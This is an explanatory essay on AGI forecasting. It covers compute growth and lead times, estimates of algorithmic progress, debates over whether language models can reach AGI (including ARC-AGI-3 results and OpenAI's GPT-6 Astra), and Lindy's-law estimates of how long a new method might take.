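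Lead times may slow growth before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will wait to see what one data centre earns before paying for a larger one. Larger projects also take longer to finish, which lengthens the time between expansions. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, a fivefold increase would take three or four years instead of one, and repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

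One reply is that the ceiling on spending is higher than it looks. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, the believer claims that developers could scale GPT-4 up 10,000-fold before the cost reached 1 percent of world output, which again means a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If so, the world could afford such a run, but investors might not choose to fund it. They are more likely to if customers want the product, and a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

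Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from 2025, concluded that growth in investment, chips and energy would probably continue to 2030. It listed a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Epoch AI also published a case for an early slowdown that year, and the data since then don't clearly favour either view. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers.

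The sceptics are surely right that spending can't keep multiplying at this rate for long. But that implies slower growth, and an argument that AGI is infeasible on hardware grounds holds only if capacity stops growing before it reaches what AGI requires. Growth of 50 percent a year, at the low end of the range projected in *Slowdown After 2028*, would still multiply computation 58-fold in ten years.

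Computing capacity would keep growing for a time even if chips stopped improving and companies kept buying the same number as now each year. If each chip lasts four years, capacity would grow to about two and a half times today's level and then stop. Purchases of computing capacity have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so all the chips now in use amount to only about 1.6 years of purchases at the present rate. After four years of level purchases, the chips in use would amount to four years' worth. From then on, each year's new chips would only replace those wearing out.

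## How better algorithms lower the requirement

Even if computing capacity levelled off in this way, it could still become enough for AGI, because the amount AGI requires can fall. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, and those methods work on chips that companies already own.

The earlier formula for closing a gap treated the requirement R as fixed. If R halves every S years while capacity C doubles every T years, it becomes

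years = log<sub>2</sub>(R / C) ÷ (1/T + 1/S).

Better algorithms can close the gap even if the stock of chips stops growing. Suppose that training an AGI with today's algorithms would take 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's training run. The requirement would have to halve about 8.6 times for a run the size of Grok 4's to be enough. If it halves every eight months, that will take 5.8 years.

*Algorithmic progress* reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It differs from better utilization, which gets the same operations done sooner. *Effective compute*, whose growth Cotra underestimated, counts algorithmic progress as if it were extra hardware. For example, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> if its methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about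 tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.5 and higher spending a factor of 2.5, which leaves a little under 3 for algorithms. If the hardware stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by that last factor each year.

### How researchers measure it

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new models and compare them. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 popular image classifiers in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation than it originally had, which means the requirement halved every 16 months.

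Most later estimates use records of models that developers have already trained. A researcher collects each model's training computation, release date and test scores, fits an equation that relates them, and works out how much less computation reaches the same score a year later. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard equation for a language model's error in predicting text:

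L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms on the right are constants. To account for better algorithms, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, so a later model counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than it really was. They fitted the equation to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, and most writers who say "threefold a year" take the figure from this estimate.

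A second group that included Anson Ho wanted a broader measure than error on text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, the method behind Epoch AI's index. They related the score to training computation F by

capability = k × ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from Meta's Llama models, because each Llama family contains several sizes trained by one recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

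A year after a model is trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, b is 0.297 higher, so ln F can be lower by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 for the same capability. Since e<sup>1.77</sup> is about 6, matching the model then takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer who uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP again gets a model that scores about 0.3 points higher. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, so on this estimate holding computation constant would have cut the rate of progress by a little under half. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap that better algorithms and data alone would have taken three and a half years to close.

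The sixfold figure is uncertain because k is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family implies that the computation required falls fourfold each year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When k is low, extra computation explains less of the improvement in performance, so a larger share is attributed to algorithms.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper does not use an equation of this kind. It takes several levels on an index that averages ten tests, finds the least computation any model had used to reach each level, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted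 average was 57-fold.

Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold estimate starts from Grok 3, which took a very large training run. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation by Epoch AI's estimate, but algorithms had not become ten times more efficient in that week. MIRI's overall guess for the following year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. One critic in the comments called the method unreliable but still predicted a 13-fold fall.

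### Why the estimates disagree

| What falls | Fall per year | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to reach a fixed error in predicting text | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Computation to reach a fixed capability score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 |
| Computation for later models to match an earlier one | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 200 | MIRI |

MIRI measured how much less computation developers need to match an existing model. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for 3 percent of the training computation. Because distillation requires a trained teacher, it can reduce the computation needed for a second AGI but not for the first. The 16- to 57-fold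 figures therefore don't rebut the claim that the first AGI is out of reach.

Some of the computation saved in training is also used up later, when the model answers questions. To check the trend, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took 11 times less computation to train, and did better on tests. But it reasons at length before answering, so it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's questions. MIRI estimates that it cost $38 to test, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

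The 2024 estimate probably understates how much better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for present models. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in computation would have.

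The statistics are weak too. Ho and his coauthors assumed in 2024 that all developers' methods were equally good at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have made progress look much faster or slower than it was. With newer data, the same method gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 instead of 1.8 to 5.3. The agreement on "threefold" is also partly luck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with nearly the same number, but one is about pretraining, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is about the price of running finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that this price falls 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

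In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's personal best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all stages of training combined, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. The evidence supports no estimate more exact than "several times a year" for the tests that researchers use.

### How much of it is better data

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two networks are not very different in design. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from changes in training data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included huge quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions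 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover them.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tried to separate the two causes in a September 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP each. Over the six years, better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two factors.

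For a hardware argument, it doesn't matter whether the requirement falls because of better algorithms or better training data. But the gains from better data may run out sooner. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used were selected from the same web crawl, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock of text can only help so much. Artificial text might get around that limit, but they did not test this.

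### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. The innovations they tested together made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for those they could not test brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, whereas the method of Ho and colleagues had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

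Much of the difference comes from the transformer, the network design behind present language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. It needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, and multiplied three gains:

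- 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers
- 3.7 for a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which also matters more in large runs
- 2.6 for everything else

The product is about 3,400. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips in the same period.

This makes the annual rate depend on which model is used for comparison. Suppose that developers add one improvement to the transformer that always halves the computation it needs, and then train larger models every year. Their models would seem to get 63 percent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM of the same size, but would remain only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If training runs stopped getting larger, the efficiency gain over the LSTM would stop growing too.

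However, the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation requires the curves to hold for another five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs for large runs than tuning transformers.

Small models have also improved more than these experiments would suggest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The least computation any major developer used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Both figures measure catching up to a score that earlier models had already reached, and they include gains from distillation and from practice on test-like questions.

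Mertens and colleagues found that computation mattered far more at the frontier. The computation behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved only 7.5-fold. Growth in computation alone could account for the whole rise in the top score. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that leading models would have improved at more than half their actual pace if computation had stayed fixed. The discrepancy may be partly because the series used by Mertens and colleagues ends with GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. The much smaller o1-mini, which reasons at length, has a higher capability score in *A Rosetta Stone*.

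The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale does little to support scepticism about today's largest data centres, which are already big enough to get the full benefit of transformers. It is a stronger objection to predictions about small machines. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, discusses a future in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. If most gains need large training runs, that future is further off than a rate of 3- to 60-fold a year would imply.

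### From test scores to AGI

Nobody can measure how fast the computing requirement for an ability is falling until some system has that ability. These rates all describe things that models could already do, and applying them to AGI assumes that its requirement falls at the same rate. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct approach interactive model*, includes a separate adjustment for this because progress in one domain (in this case, image recognition) may be faster or slower than progress towards AGI.

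The measured contribution of algorithms can change completely with the choice of test. Epoch AI points out that algorithms seem to have contributed little if the target is easy, because older methods reach it with a little more computation, and nearly everything if the target is hard, because older methods might never reach it. AGI is the hardest target. Today's methods might reach it with 400 times the computation, in which case a steady fall in the requirement is a sensible model. But they might fail at any scale, and then R is infinite until someone finds a method that works. Annual gains in different subjects also can't be multiplied together, so a tenfold gain in mathematics one year and a tenfold gain in programming the next do not make a hundredfold gain.

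Some evidence suggests that better methods give models new abilities as well as reducing the computation needed for existing ones. Anson Ho observes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities recently improved during a year when training computation grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists qualitatively new capabilities among the effects of algorithmic advances.

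No one knows how far the requirement could fall. Some sceptics argue from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. For many problems, an exact solution quickly becomes impractical to compute. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, replies that these results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and that a good approximation can take far less computation. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible.

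Algorithmic progress can still run out. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a history of classic computing problems, found that improvements became rarer after the 1970s, possibly because some algorithms were already as good as they could be. Nobody has shown that AI training is near such a limit. The lifetime anchor, which leaves out the work of evolution, is 1/500 of the computation used to train Grok 4, so there may be much room for improvement.

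### Would progress continue without more chips?

Many algorithmic innovations have needed little computation to develop, though a freeze in hardware might still slow progress in algorithms, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation behind each. A team with only eight H100s could have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked with a short test. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, some 12 million times less than the training of Grok 4.

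However, the computation needed to develop better algorithms is growing. Among innovations that required significant computation, the amount used rose 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware they used rose 2.1-fold a year. On that trend, the median project in 2028 will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. The chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to 20 million H100s. If that stock stopped growing, a thousand such projects running at once would need all of it by about 2032.

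Barnett counted only what published papers report, which leaves out failed experiments, later tests at full scale and everything companies keep secret. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would presumably waste fewer of them.

Economists ask whether more thinking by researchers can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found that thinking easily replaces computation in one version of their analysis but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and says it is still unclear whether the need for experiments grows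 this way.

Even if the second version is right, algorithms could still improve during a freeze. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the largest runs would stop growing too, and experiments would no longer have to keep up with them. Researchers would lose the gains that come from scale but keep any improvements they could find at a fixed size. The closest thing to an estimate of those improvements is the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured by comparing models trained with a fixed amount of computation. That rate comes from very small models and leaves out reasoning and artificial data.

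The table shows how long it would take for a training run the size of Grok 4's to be sufficient, if computation never grows and the requirement falls at a steady rate.

| Requirement today, as a multiple of Grok 4 | Years at 1.57-fold | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (brain-sized network, one-second horizon) | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 400 (a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP) | 13 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
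| 600 million (brain-sized network, one-year horizon) | 45 | 18 | 9 |

If the gap is 400 and algorithms improve at the slowest of these rates, someone could assume that hardware stays fixed and still defend the claim that AGI will not exist by 2035. To defend the same claim about 2050, they would have to argue that the requirement is far larger, or that algorithms will improve much more slowly than that.

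## The claim that today's AI methods cannot reach AGI

These waiting times assume that, with today's methods, some finite amount of computation would be enough. Many AI researchers doubt it. They think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, lack something AGI needs, and that larger ones will lack it too. Their argument has four steps:

1. AGI needs a certain capacity, such as the ability to keep learning on the job.
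2. Large language models don't have it.
3. Training larger ones on more data won't supply it.
4. So nobody will build AGI by scaling up large language models.

If step 3 is true, cheaper chips and bigger data centres can't get today's methods to AGI. But forecasting that AGI won't be built by a given date also requires assuming that nobody will get a better method working by then.

### What might be missing

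In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a news agency that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). He thinks LLMs lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. For example, someone carrying a full cup can foresee that it might spill. Language models learn mostly from text, and people seldom write down this kind of everyday knowledge. LeCun wants to train neural networks to predict events in video and other sensory data, so that they can plan by comparing the likely results of different actions.

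Some researchers think that even video would not be enough. The robotics chapter of AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a system that only watches learns which events go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. But the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to machines that perform at a human level in the physical world, and it describes a body as helpful but not strictly necessary for learning causes.

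LeCun has also argued that language models must become less reliable as their answers get longer. If each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is one in a thousand, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent for 5,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake.

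Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the main weakness of today's AI methods is generalization. He argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on cases that don't. More data makes these failures rarer but not predictable, because it never covers every case. He would combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in algebra, because such rules also apply to new cases. A rule for adding two numbers, for example, works on numbers that nobody has added before.

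Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learned the way a brain does would behave, thinks today's AI methods fall short of AGI because they lack continual learning. Developers train a model and then freeze its weights, so nothing it encounters afterwards changes them. People keep learning. All eight billion have basically the same kind of brain, and any of them who takes up industrial design can work out how to do it. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating its training text, so if one phrase often follows another there, the model learns to produce them in that order. A person who hears a strange remark doesn't start repeating it, and may ask what the speaker is talking about. Byrnes believes, but doesn't claim to have shown, that further training can't turn an imitator into a system that keeps learning.

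A model can still use new material in its prompt without any change to its weights. People disagree about how much a model can learn this way. A manual fits easily into a prompt, but several years' experience of a job does not. Products may also lack continual learning for a commercial reason. Developers release new models every few months, and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each one. The absence of the feature is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nobody could build it.

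### What researchers said in 2025

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI ran for the same report. In it, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, about 20 percent were students, and just over half were in North America.

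Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as one about scaling up language models, rather than current approaches in general. This hides how vague the question was, because respondents had to decide for themselves whether a language model with a new kind of memory counted as a scaled-up current approach or a different one. The article doesn't exaggerate their doubt, since anyone who thinks all current approaches together will fall short must also think language models will.

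The 76 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered the ones on robotics. The reasoning questions produced a widely repeated result, that over 60 percent of researchers think human-level reasoning needs techniques that are at least half symbolic. That result represents about 160 people, some of whom presumably chose the topic because they work on symbolic methods.

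Still, the survey is reasonable evidence that many specialists accepted step 4 in early 2025. It doesn't indicate how soon another method might appear, and someone who answered "very unlikely" could expect AGI by 2035 without contradicting themselves.

### Where one method ends and the next begins

Since LeCun and Marcus first made their arguments, developers have changed language models in ways that bear on each of the missing capacities. In reasoning training, they reward a model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and the model learns to write out long chains of steps and review them. A model that corrects its earlier mistakes no longer fits LeCun's formula, which assumes that mistakes are permanent. Tools let a model use a calculator or a program for arithmetic, and these follow exact rules of the kind Marcus wants. Notes and stored reasoning let a model build on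 earlier work, which is a small part of what Byrnes means by continual learning.

Are these systems still large language models? The answer decides what the claim means.

| What counts as "today's methods" | What the claim then amounts to |
|---|---|
| Training a network to predict text, on a larger scale | Plausible, but no leading developer relies on this alone |
| The same network with reasoning training, tools and memory | A substantial claim that test results can count against |
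| Deep neural networks of any kind | A much stronger claim, which LeCun himself rejects |
| Whatever has not yet produced AGI | True by definition |

The sceptics may well have been right on the strict reading in the first row, but the limit doesn't delay AGI much if developers can get past it by adding a stage of training or a file of notes.

Nobody explicitly states the position in the last row, though people can drift into it. If someone treats every task a model fails as evidence of the limits of language models, and every task it passes as evidence that it is no longer a language model, no result could count against the claim. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse by calling every future system a language model, whatever it contains.

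OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to draw the boundary of today's methods. When Astra played unfamiliar games, it kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were and which moves to make in which order. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He has a point if he meant that a capable system would need to manipulate symbols. But if he meant that engineers would have to build separate machinery for symbols, the notes don't support him, because a model can write notation as it writes any other text. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't yet tell whether OpenAI built such machinery.

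The claim is testable only if critics state, before seeing the results, which additions to today's methods are allowed and which tests the resulting system will fail.

### The tests that critics named in advance

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to this. François Chollet, an AI researcher who has long criticised the view that scaling is enough, designed the first of them in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

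When the second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, leading models scored under 5 percent, and some sceptics cited this as a reason to expect no AGI by 2030. A public competition that year drew 1,455 teams. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of them had reached 24 percent on a private set of puzzles by November, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. When the third version came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated. It credited much of the gain to scaffolding, the software that organizes a model's attempts at a problem.

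ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had said in advance that as long as people learned such games far better than machines, "we do not have AGI". At launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent. Six months later, Astra finished nearly all of the games.

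| Model | Date | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns use different *harnesses*, the software that shows a game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so they fit in the model's working memory.

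*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out this gap and ARC Prize's revision of five metrics after the launch, but its title overstates the case. Astra chose every move under both harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent with similar memory features, though this comparison is rough because OpenAI measured Sol's score itself. From Sol to Astra, scores rose by about 55 points in the standard set-up and about 60 in the other, so the harness can't explain the improvement between the models.

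The gap shows how much memory matters. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5 percent at its low reasoning setting, 62.7 percent at its maximum, and 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off, so more reasoning didn't always raise the score. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs used about half as many tokens on the games that both set-ups solved. A model that loses its earlier reasoning apparently has to use many tokens to reconstruct it.

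When OpenAI published the higher score for Sol in July, Chollet said which such features a test should allow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. That rule is sensible for judging what a product can do, though the standard harness remains the better way to compare models from different companies. The choice matters less to the claim about today's methods than the dispute over it might suggest, because a system that scores 62.7 percent on a test its predecessors failed almost completely already contradicts the expectation that the method would be stuck.

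ARC Prize had also wrongly expected that machines might finish the games but would need many more moves than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed that level, so it excludes those who gave up.

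A typical person would score below the human score of 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this score means at least two people beat each game, and the designers revised or dropped games that proved too hard.

If Astra counts as a language model, these results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's view. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game. A system that can learn a game in the equivalent of ten minutes, and keep what it learned in its working memory, may still be unable to learn a profession over ten months. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes success easy to check. Marcus expects models to do best on such tasks and to have many more problems with open-ended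 ones.

### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted that he gave no definition or further evidence. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra.

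ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which is consistent with its warning at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A system that fails a test ordinary people pass falls short of human ability, but passing the test removes only one reason to think a system falls short. Still, the reasons that sceptics gave in advance keep disappearing.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement on these games when measured by moves, but fell far short when measured by energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 in all. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*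 (2026) pointed out in late October that Astra's ARC results do not show whether it meets this standard, and that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

Marcus replied to Huang that Astra falls short of the usual definitions of AGI. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage ten difficult tasks, and Marcus can check Astra against that list. On the day Astra launched, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. By 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The list comes from one critic's bet and has no official standing, but a system that did all ten tasks would be hard for him to dismiss because he fixed the list almost two years before Astra existed.

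Nobody has shown that Astra can do nearly everything a human mind can do, so step 3 remains undecided. Astra could fall short of AGI because its method can't reach it, or because its developers haven't yet developed the method far enough.

### How long a new method might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Scott Alexander argues that even if the sceptics are right that AGI needs a new method, it may not be far off. He estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

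The rule follows from one assumption. Take the interval between two major advances, and suppose that today falls at a random point in it. Let u be the fraction of the interval that has already passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t<sub>0</sub> years have passed, the whole interval is t<sub>0</sub>/u years long, so the remaining wait is t<sub>0</sub>(1 − u)/u. That is longer than t years whenever u is less than t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t), and so

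P(wait longer than t) = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

The median wait is t<sub>0</sub>, the time already elapsed, and there is a 25 percent chance that the advance comes within the next t<sub>0</sub>/3.

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, nine years before 2026, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI requires a new method should see a 25 percent chance of one within three to five years, about as long as people who think language models are enough expect AGI to take.

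#### The choice of past event

The only information about AI in the formula is a date, so the choice of date determines the answer. The table shows the formula's results for four of the landmarks Alexander lists.

| Advance as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
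| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the middle two rows because he reads LeCun as wanting something new within deep learning, which requires an advance on the scale of the transformer, and Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else, which might require an advance on the scale of deep learning itself. He also thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. A critic who thinks the field went wrong before 2010 could fairly use the last row, which gives a median date of 2085.

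Someone who had applied the formula in 1976, nine years after the first networks with several layers, would also have got a median wait of nine years. The next landmark on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The formula gives a wait at least that long a probability of 9/43, or 21 percent, so the case doesn't refute it. With the transformer as the reference, the formula gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years and a one in ten chance of waiting more than 81.

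Alexander nevertheless calls the estimate a useful upper bound. Easy discoveries tend to run out, but he points out that growing fields add researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems may soon do some of the research. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a shorter wait than the formula gives, but it doesn't make the formula an upper bound, because extra researchers help only if they look in the right places. Alexander himself says companies won't risk a new method while scaling still brings results.

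#### One advance or several

The formula also estimates the wait for any advance as important as the transformer, but AGI requires one that supplies what today's methods lack. If LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes have each identified a separate gap, one advance will not be enough.

If researchers work on several gaps at once and success in one doesn't affect the others, the chance of closing all of them by a given date is the product of the chances of closing each one. For two advances on the scale of the transformer, the time needed for a 25 percent chance of success rises from three years to nine, and the median from nine years to about 22. For three, the figures are 15 and 35 years. If work on the second advance can begin only after the first is made, and the time it takes follows the same distribution, the figures for two advances are 12 and 28 years.

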